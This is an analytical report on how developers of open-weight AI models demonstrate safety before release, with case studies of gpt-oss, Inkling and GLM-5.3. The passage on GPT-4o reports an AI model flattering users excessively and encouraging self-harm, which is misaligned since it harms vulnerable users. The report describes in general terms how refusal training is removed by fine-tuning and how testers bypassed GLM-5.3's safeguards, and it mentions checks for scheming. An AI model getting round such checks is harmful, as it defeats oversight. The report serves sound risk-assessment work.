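# Safety demonstrations for open-weight AI models, and whether transparency can replace them

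## What developers of open-weight models can be asked to show

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights on servers they control and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Because developers cannot take back a published model, several laws and proposals ask for a safety demonstration, in which the developer presents evidence and argument before release that the particular model's risks are acceptable. Other laws ask only for disclosure, meaning that the developer publishes or reports information about the model without having to prove that it is safe. Whether disclosure can replace a demonstration depends on what a demonstration would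 have to establish, which depends on what changes when the weights are released.

### Weights and degrees of openness

Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer arrives at them through training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who can download the finished weights gets the model without paying that cost. They can run it on their own machines or fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples to change the model's behavior. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, and someone else might use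 the same procedure to teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, all free of restrictions on use. Most models called "open source" come without the training data or the training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects to the label because nobody outside the company can rebuild such a model or check how it was made. The distinction matters much more for transparency than for misuse, since a person who wants to remove the safeguards needs only the weights. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted the models anyway.

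Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. A researcher can study the model's internals, a clinic can run it without sending patient records to another company, and a small team can adapt it to a language that commercial developers neglect. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that users can depend on an open model because no provider can alter or withdraw a copy they already hold. Open models also tend to be cheaper. A long run in AISI's tests cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed Claude model that got equally far. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that a downloaded model is one of the few ways for much of the Global South to have AI capacity of its own, because only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those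 have the chips for advanced AI. Evidence on economy-wide gains is thinner. Özcan and colleagues found few studies specific to open-weight models, so they had to draw analogies from open-source software.

### What a developer gives up on publication

The first safeguard a developer loses by releasing a model's weights is the ability to recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected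 version but could not have made anyone switch. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies on private disks would remain.

Releasing the weights also ends the developer's ability to monitor use. The developer of a closed model receives every request, so it can check who its customers are, notice a pattern of abuse and close an account. When someone runs downloaded weights on private hardware, the developer receives nothing, so it cannot see misuse and has trouble tracing a harm to the person who caused it.

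Closed developers also run filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers for content such as instructions for growing a pathogen. An open-weight developer can publish filters alongside the weights, which helps honest companies that build on the model, but a hostile user will leave them out.

The only safeguards that stay with released weights are those put there by training, chiefly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training is easy to undo. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing. That attack worked on a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to its customers, and Gomes concludes that restricting open weights does not address the deeper weakness. This is a fair point, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect what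 customers submit and can shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led open ones by less than a year. AISI tests models on hacking tasks of graded difficulty and on breaking into simulated networks. In July it found that leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index maintained by the research group Epoch AI and reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found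 that the gap had broadly held by December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks.

The gap looks smaller on general ability. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the public closed frontier, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. These figures could understate the gap, because Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI's figure is biased towards overstating the gap, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

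AISI treats the few months between the release of a closed model and an open one of equal strength as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. That is not long to patch a hospital network. The short gap also means that when a new open model arrives, the developer of the equivalent closed model may well still be relying on monitoring and filters to keep the risk down.

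### Four claims a developer can make

Engineers in other dangerous industries make this kind of argument in a safety case, which states a claim, usually that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting, and supports it with explicit arguments and evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers and hospitals have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues think the AI versions fall short of the original. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument, whereas AI developers tend to test a finished model and argue from finding nothing wrong. A traditional safety case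 is also kept in use and revised until the system is retired. An open-weight developer can make careful decisions during development and revise the safety case after release, but it can't revise the copies of the model that others have already downloaded.

Publishing a model's weights also limits which safety arguments a developer can use. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts these arguments into four types: inability (the system is incapable of catastrophe), control (outside measures contain it), trustworthiness (it behaves well although it could do harm), and deference (credible AI advisers vouch for it). Control arguments mostly stop applying once the weights are public, because the measures depend on the developer running the model. Trustworthiness gives no assurance once anyone can retrain the model to behave badly, and deference would require advisers to vouch for every later version. That leaves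 inability, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on this argument and that it will fail as models cross dangerous thresholds. A closed developer can then turn to control, but an open-weight developer needs something else, and there are four claims it can make.

A developer can claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability even after modification. The evidence has to come from worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer or a tester trains the model to be as dangerous as possible and then measures the result, rather than from tests with the safeguards in place. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after removal of their safeguards and found that the difference in dangerous capability grew with model size. The best-known example of the claim is in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*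 (2025), which reports that the larger model did not reach the company's "High" level in biological and chemical risk or in cyber risk after adversarial fine-tuning. Such a finding depends on the strength of the attack tested, and an outsider may have better data or a method the tester never tried, such as merging two models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the rigorous estimation of worst cases as an unsolved problem.

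A developer whose model might be dangerous without its safeguards can instead claim that the safeguards survive modification. The evidence for this claim is a record of determined attempts to remove them, preferably by people who did not design them, showing how many examples, training steps and dollars each attempt took. The leading example is filtering the training data. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that a model trained without texts on biological hazards resisted learning the subject more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Even a tenfold improvement may be a small obstacle, though. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they leave open whether the difficulty of finding suitable training data would slow an attacker down. One skilled team can also strip a model of its safeguards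 and upload the result for everyone else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

A claim of low marginal risk, unlike the others, concedes that the model may be dangerous. The developer argues that release adds little to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. Supporting this argument requires running the same tests on the new model and on the alternatives. OpenAI made the claim for gpt-oss after finding that, on most of its biological evaluations, at least one other open model already scored at or near the same level. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing the model with other open models shows what its release adds to the uncontrolled supply. Almost any open release looks harmless when compared with closed models,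 because open models trail them by a few months. But that comparison ignores the safeguards on closed models, which an open release lacks. Even with the right baseline, Bengio and colleagues warn, increments that each look acceptable can add up to a large increase in total risk.

Finally, a developer can argue that society is ready for the model. Under the threshold proposed by Tse and colleagues, the danger depends on what the model can do, who can use it and in what surroundings, and a release becomes unacceptable when these together exceed society's capacity to absorb the harm. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next. A developer that wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws might argue that defenders have had equally good closed models for six months and have used them to repair the most important systems. To support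 this, it would need figures on those repairs. For a biological risk, it would need to know how many DNA suppliers screen their orders. The developer controls almost none of these facts, and the evidence is scarce. Bengio and colleagues found little on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms, and resilience varies from place to place, while the weights can be downloaded anywhere.

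### Where the burden of proof lies

A rule that demands proof before release puts the burden on the developer, who must keep the weights private if the evidence is missing or ambiguous. Özcan and colleagues favour this default. They would have developers open a model only on credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, and they do not treat the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse to date as a sign of safety. Their argument is persuasive mainly because a mistaken release cannot be undone, while a mistaken delay only postpones the benefits by some months. It is weakened by the state of the science, because if nobody can yet measure the worst case rigorously, regulators could refuse every capable model or accept almost any test, depending on how strict they are.

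Under a disclosure rule, the developer publishes the model along with the required information, and the burden of proof falls on whoever thinks it too dangerous, often after the weights are out. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view of the burden in 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and that the government should build the capacity to monitor and act. Gomes also defends openness by arguing that restriction drives people to unsupervised channels. The evidence for this comes largely from export controls on chips, which smugglers have evaded on a large scale. It suggests that restrictions on weights might have the same effect, since weights are easier to copy than chips, but it does not show that delaying a model's first publication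 would.

With liability after harm, nobody has to show anything until someone is hurt. The injured person then has to trace the injury to a defect and the defect to a defendant, which is hard when several parties have handled the model and no one kept logs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but covers commercial distribution. Gomes therefore sees liability as giving companies an incentive but not addressing non-commercial misuse. Liability also depends on a defendant who can pay, and there may not be one after a catastrophe.

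People often lump together several kinds of disclosure. Published weights let an outsider run the model and attack it, which is more than any closed developer offers the public. To learn how the developer made the model, an outsider also needs the data and the code, for example to check whether the developer removed the hazardous texts it says it removed. Test results show what the developer found, and others can repeat the work if the developer also publishes its methods. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' reports often omit how much data they filtered. A risk policy describes what a company intends to do with its models in general, but it is not evidence about any particular model. Meta had such a policy when it released what were then its most advanced models, but according to Özcan and colleagues, it published no assessment of those models against the policy. Incident reports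 arrive after the harm, and the developer of an open-weight model may hear of an incident only if somebody else reports it.

### Four questions for comparing the rules

Proof, disclosure and liability can look alike because each may lead a company to publish a document about risk. They differ in what evidence they produce, who checks it, who can stop the release, and who is held responsible for the result.

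Developers can be asked to show that someone has tested the model as an attacker would use it. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Someone also has to check the results. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the gpt-oss results, but a reader who doubts an internal review has to find an outside body with the access, computing power and skill to repeat the tests.

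A reviewer who finds a problem may still have no power to act on it. Özcan and colleagues write that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. A legal veto would stop such releases only by developers within the law's reach. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and argues that an American ban would leave open-weight development to companies that American regulators cannot stop.

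Responsibility for harm done with an altered model is the least settled of these matters. One person may strip a model's safeguards, a second may upload the altered copy, a website may host it, and someone in another country may use it in an attack. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be accountable in such cases. Tse and colleagues, who write partly on behalf of a company that publishes open-weight models, also leave the question open.

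## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July 2025. A few days before the planned date, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company needed more time for safety tests and did not know how long they would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted Aidan Clark, a head of research at the company, as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the weights on 5 August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It set out its argument for the release in a model card and a research paper, focusing on the larger, more capable model.

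### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI claimed that even an attacker who retrained gpt-oss-120b could not raise it to the "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and that the model's marginal risk in biology was low.

"High" is a term from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. The policy lets OpenAI deploy a High model only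 with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI would have few such safeguards after publishing the weights, so the release more or less depended on gpt-oss falling short of High.

The framework also tracks whether a model can speed up AI research. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports OpenAI's tests, leaves that category out of the simulated attack. The OpenAI researchers who ran the tests judged that gpt-oss was not close to the threshold and that a modest amount of further training was unlikely to get it there.

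### The simulated attack

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss with worst-case fine-tuning, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful outputs), can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They also assumed that the attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which is reasonable because anyone who could would have little need for OpenAI's weights. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

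OpenAI first trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost nothing, and it did as well as before on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI therefore had to base its case for release on what the model was unable to do.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web, because earlier OpenAI models had scored much better on biological risk tests with a browser. They added specialist question sets and created new material on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts. Assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice would have, but the researchers think this helps them estimate the most that a novice could gain.

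The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden string. The model had a terminal with standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level puzzles out of training to use in the final test.

### Results in biology

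OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with human experts on four main biology tests.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' consensus answers | Between the two |
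| ProtocolQA | Faults in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Faults in unpublished protocols that scientists have used themselves | 36.4% | Below |

The model knew a great deal about biology but was poor at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's argument relies heavily on that weakness. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, notes that o3, a closed OpenAI model, had already beaten the expert baselines on all of the company's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA.

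OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. Gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and trailed it on the other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, collaborated on four more tests, where the two models scored about the same on average.

The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though often by a small margin. It clearly beat all three on TroubleshootingBench, and on SecureBio's tests it led R1 by about three to five points. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor a browser, at least one other open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available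 from open models without significantly advancing them.

The comparison was biased against gpt-oss because the researchers fine-tuned it but did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. They therefore probably underestimated how dangerous the rivals could become. The timing, however, helped OpenAI's case. R1 was the main comparison at first, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests. OpenAI ran follow-up tests and found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, though SecureBio had already finished its analysis. If OpenAI had kept to its original comparison, the marginal risk of gpt-oss would have looked larger.

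These tests also measure the threshold only indirectly. A model is rated High because of what it enables a novice to do, but most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in the work. None of them had a novice use the model in a laboratory.

### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on the professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed three percentage points below o3's. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided.

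Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why training did little to improve the model's hacking. The original model never refused their cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not reveal any hidden ability. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses: the model misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. The researchers also tried training on successful examples from another model and choosing the best of several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four points.

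An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers modelled the share of puzzles solved within *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*), where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* allows for repeated attempts failing in similar ways. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Hundreds of failed break-ins would probably alert the owner of a live network, but the researchers accept that a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws offline. The High threshold covers both running whole attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, so the evidence is weaker for the part about flaws. The training data also contained no examples of real, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

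### From the scores to the decision

OpenAI reasoned that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable overall than o3, and that o3 was below High. The published scores support the comparison with o3 fairly well. The rating of o3 was OpenAI's own judgement, and the margin in biology was thin. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and in July 2025 OpenAI had treated another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

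The Safety Advisory Group, which agreed that gpt-oss-120b fell short of High, consists of OpenAI leaders. Under the framework, it makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision to release, but that a final judgement on risk also depends on threat models and safeguards. In the conference version of the paper, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) replaced the abstract's remark about the decision with the conclusion that the net new harm from release "is limited", which rests the case more openly on marginal risk.

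### METR's review and the private thresholds

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and results from a trial attack on o4-mini, a smaller closed model. They also had a one-hour session to question the researchers.

METR could recommend additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, but only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using obtainable data. The time limit would have ruled out, for example, a months-long laboratory study with novices. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

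METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Some of the recommendations led OpenAI to improve its evidence. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It added training data on faulty protocols. It also reported refusals separately from failures of ability, so readers could see when refusals had lowered a score.

METR and OpenAI appear to count the adopted recommendations differently. According to METR, the model card indicates that OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The card gives no separate figure for METR, and says only that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. Neither document explains the difference, but it most likely comes from a request for clear criteria for rating a model High, which OpenAI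 lists as implemented and METR counts as only partly addressed.

METR asked OpenAI which results would make a model High, including which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The public framework does not answer the question either, because it does not discuss the details of the capability tests, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes.

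On the Tacit Knowledge test, every model OpenAI tested beat the 63% baseline but none beat the 80% one, so whether gpt-oss reached expert level depends on which baseline counts. A reader can't tell how OpenAI weighed the two. Setting thresholds in advance is supposed to stop a company from changing them after it sees the scores, but outsiders can't check for such changes if they never saw the original thresholds. METR suggested that developers publish their thresholds, or at least share them with reviewers before testing begins.

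METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve its account before publication. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper, saying the draft was confidential. The passage concerned OpenAI's response on the criteria for High. METR deserves credit for disclosing the edit, but readers cannot see how the paper changed on the point that most needed outside scrutiny.

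### How long the result holds

Wallace and colleagues set out to find the worst case, yet the model card describes the model's cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds on what it can do. The two are compatible if "worst case" means the worst that OpenAI managed to produce. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not try adding back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training, although the filtering had no obvious effect on the model's biology scores. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, but Tse and colleagues argue that a worst-case analysis should cover many other kinds of modification, including editing the weights directly and removing parts of the network.

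This kind of upper bound applies only to the kind of attacker the test assumed. After release, attackers can use the same weights with better software, cheaper computing and training data written by stronger models. Someone with more money could also exceed the bound without meaning any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains the model and publishes the new weights, which others could then develop further. OpenAI did not ask its reviewers to consider this case.

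OpenAI's claim about marginal risk is more durable. By the time an attacker has much better tools, better open models are likely to be available too, so the attacker would have little reason to start with gpt-oss. If gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do in August 2025, later improvements that help every open model equally do not change that. This is a good argument for gpt-oss, but it assumes that the improvements help other models as much. Wallace and colleagues note that models might differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or run, which test scores do not capture.

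The marginal comparison is less satisfactory as a general rule, because each new developer can use it in turn while the small increases in risk add up. Wallace and colleagues accept this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. The High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, while the marginal comparison resets the baseline to whatever is already available.

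Other developers now use gpt-oss as a baseline. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new open-weight coding model with gpt-oss-120b and two other open models, and concludes that it adds no frontier risk beyond theirs. Meta's model scored at or below the others on most of the tests, so it raised the baseline little, if at all. But Meta assumed an attacker with no expertise in developing language models and left out malicious fine-tuning, which was the most demanding part of OpenAI's test.

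### What others have found since

Meta's results broadly support OpenAI's view that gpt-oss was weak at hacking. In ten attempts at each task, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of professional-level puzzles. That was the most of the four models. It also solved two of Meta's 12 private exploitation tasks, and it failed to take over any of ten practice machines. Meta's scores may slightly understate what the model can do, because Meta noticed several "soft refusals" in which the model gave general advice about a puzzle instead of trying to solve it. OpenAI had seen no refusals in its own cybersecurity tests.

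gpt-oss's biology refusals look less dependable than OpenAI's results suggested. The released model scored about zero on the Gryphon questions because it declined to answer. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse risky biology requests, gives gpt-oss-120b a score of only 47.1%. That was the best result for any open-weight model, ahead of gpt-oss-20b at 37.1% and GLM-5.2 at 33.4%, but far behind the leading closed models. The two tests use different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. Neither score matters much if an attacker can fine-tune the model.

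Meta and *BioTIER* tested the model as OpenAI published it, so their results do not show whether a better attack could have raised it to High capability. The results apply to the ordinary user, who downloads the weights and does not retrain them.

The models OpenAI compared gpt-oss with are also well behind the present frontier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. Open models are only a few months behind closed ones, so a developer releasing a frontier open-weight model today is much less likely to be able to claim that it falls short of High. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that safe releases would then probably need safeguards that resist fine-tuning and a society better prepared for attacks.

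### Who could stop the release and who could repeat the tests

Only OpenAI could stop the release. The outside reviewers could criticise the method but could not delay publication, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether the weights should be released at all. Altman's postponement in July shows that the company was willing to hold the model back for more testing, but the company also decided when to end the delay.

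Responsibility after release is much less clear. OpenAI published the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, together with a usage policy. In the model card, OpenAI says that others will decide for themselves how to keep systems built on the model safe. That is a sensible division of work between OpenAI and a hospital or software company, but it does not identify anyone who would answer for harm done by a person who removes the model's refusals and passes it on.

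Publishing the weights lets outsiders repeat much of the demonstration. They can run gpt-oss on public tests, compare it with other open models and train it to stop refusing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* provides open-source software for measuring the effect of that training. With enough money and expertise, an outside team could also attempt the full fine-tuning, and could use methods that OpenAI did not try or that did not exist in 2025.

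Repeating the tests exactly would require OpenAI's help. The company did not publish its internal training software or some of its biology data, and its comparison used a version of o3 without refusals. It also reasonably kept the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private, since attackers could have used them directly. The published numbers do not match perfectly either, because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the model, while the model card covers the released one. An outside team could still show that gpt-oss can be made more capable than OpenAI found, but without the private thresholds, it could not say whether OpenAI would have rated that result as High.

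## How Inkling and GLM-5.3 were cleared for release

In the summer of 2026, two developers published open-weight models after doing part of the work that OpenAI had done for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines, an American company, released Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, arguing that they added no material risk beyond that of models people could already download. That argument was harder to make for Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which was far better at hacking than its predecessor. Z.AI first offered the model as a hosted service and held back the weights for two weeks.

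### The case for Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 blog post, explains the company's decision to release Inkling. The model was not among the most capable of its time, so the company mainly asked whether releasing it would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It accepted that a model can add risk without outscoring its rivals, for example if it is easier to obtain or customise, or can handle images and sound as well as text.

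Thinking Machines ran three sets of internal tests. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, and tested what the models knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including tasks in which the model operates tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company says the two models performed in line with other open-weight models on all three sets.

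Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' rules for how the model should behave. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous CBRN and hacking capabilities. Apollo Research looked for scheming (the pursuit of hidden aims), sabotage, and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open models allow. It also reports that tests of safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The finding about safeguards is not very reassuring, because people can strip the safeguards from those other models too.

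Thinking Machines ran the fine-tuning study itself, training variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and putting them through its CBRN and hacking tests. The variants gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking, whereas the Thinking Machines post describes only the removal of refusals. Its result therefore doesn't show what a richer attacker could achieve by teaching the model more biology.

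The post gives no test scores for either model, with or without refusals. It does not name the open models in the comparison or state how large a difference would have counted as material. OpenAI also kept its thresholds private, but it did publish its scores and those of rival models. Because Inkling's weights are public, the comparison for that model can be checked, but anyone working from the post alone has to rerun the whole comparison.

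The missing details matter more because the case rests on testers not finding things. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University). Without knowing how many hours the testers had or what they tried, readers cannot tell whether a search that found nothing was thorough or brief.

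### Two weeks between GLM-5.3 and its weights

Z.AI, known in China as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. But Z.AI had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

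On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8%. It improved more at turning flaws into working attacks. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks under a six-hour limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 70 for Kimi K3, the next best Chinese model in Z.AI's table. That is more than three times as many as its open predecessor solved, which adds a good deal to the capabilities attackers can download. Z.AI deserves credit for publishing these numbers, but the model card reports only what the model can do, not the results of the safety evaluation Z.AI carried out before releasing the weights.

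Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.AI, base their account of the release order on the company's own statement on X. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations.

Reports from the launch only partly fit this order. Yang (杨, 2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* ("Zhipu releases GLM-5.3"), wrote that every subscriber to Z.AI's coding service could use the model from 14 August, and that the weights would follow within two weeks. SiliconANGLE also reported that subscribers had access at launch. Vetted partners therefore came first only if they had the model before the announcement, which they may well have. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities and several security firms, including Qi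 An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners in trials that had already found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Axios, however, attributes these discoveries to Z.AI's GLM models in general, so some may have come from older versions.

The partners also seem to have had a less restricted model than the public. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI reserved sensitive exploit features for them and added safeguards against malicious requests. This is a sensible way to stage a release, because subscribers can write software with the model while security firms use its full abilities to look for flaws. But this arrangement lasts only as long as the company hosts the model. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were published.

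Z.AI announced the length of the delay before it had finished the evaluation. A fixed date lets defenders plan around it, but it suggests that Z.AI did not expect the evaluation to change its mind. Tse and colleagues mention no result that would have kept the weights private. Yang reports that Z.AI would use the two weeks to harden the model, limiting its use in attacks while keeping its value for defence. The hardening appears to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who tested the model for Anthropic, a competitor, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks.

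Two weeks is also a short head start for defenders. Anthropic announced its own hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Z.AI's temporary guardrails with Anthropic and OpenAI's requirement that organisations register before using the companies' models with the strongest exploit skills.

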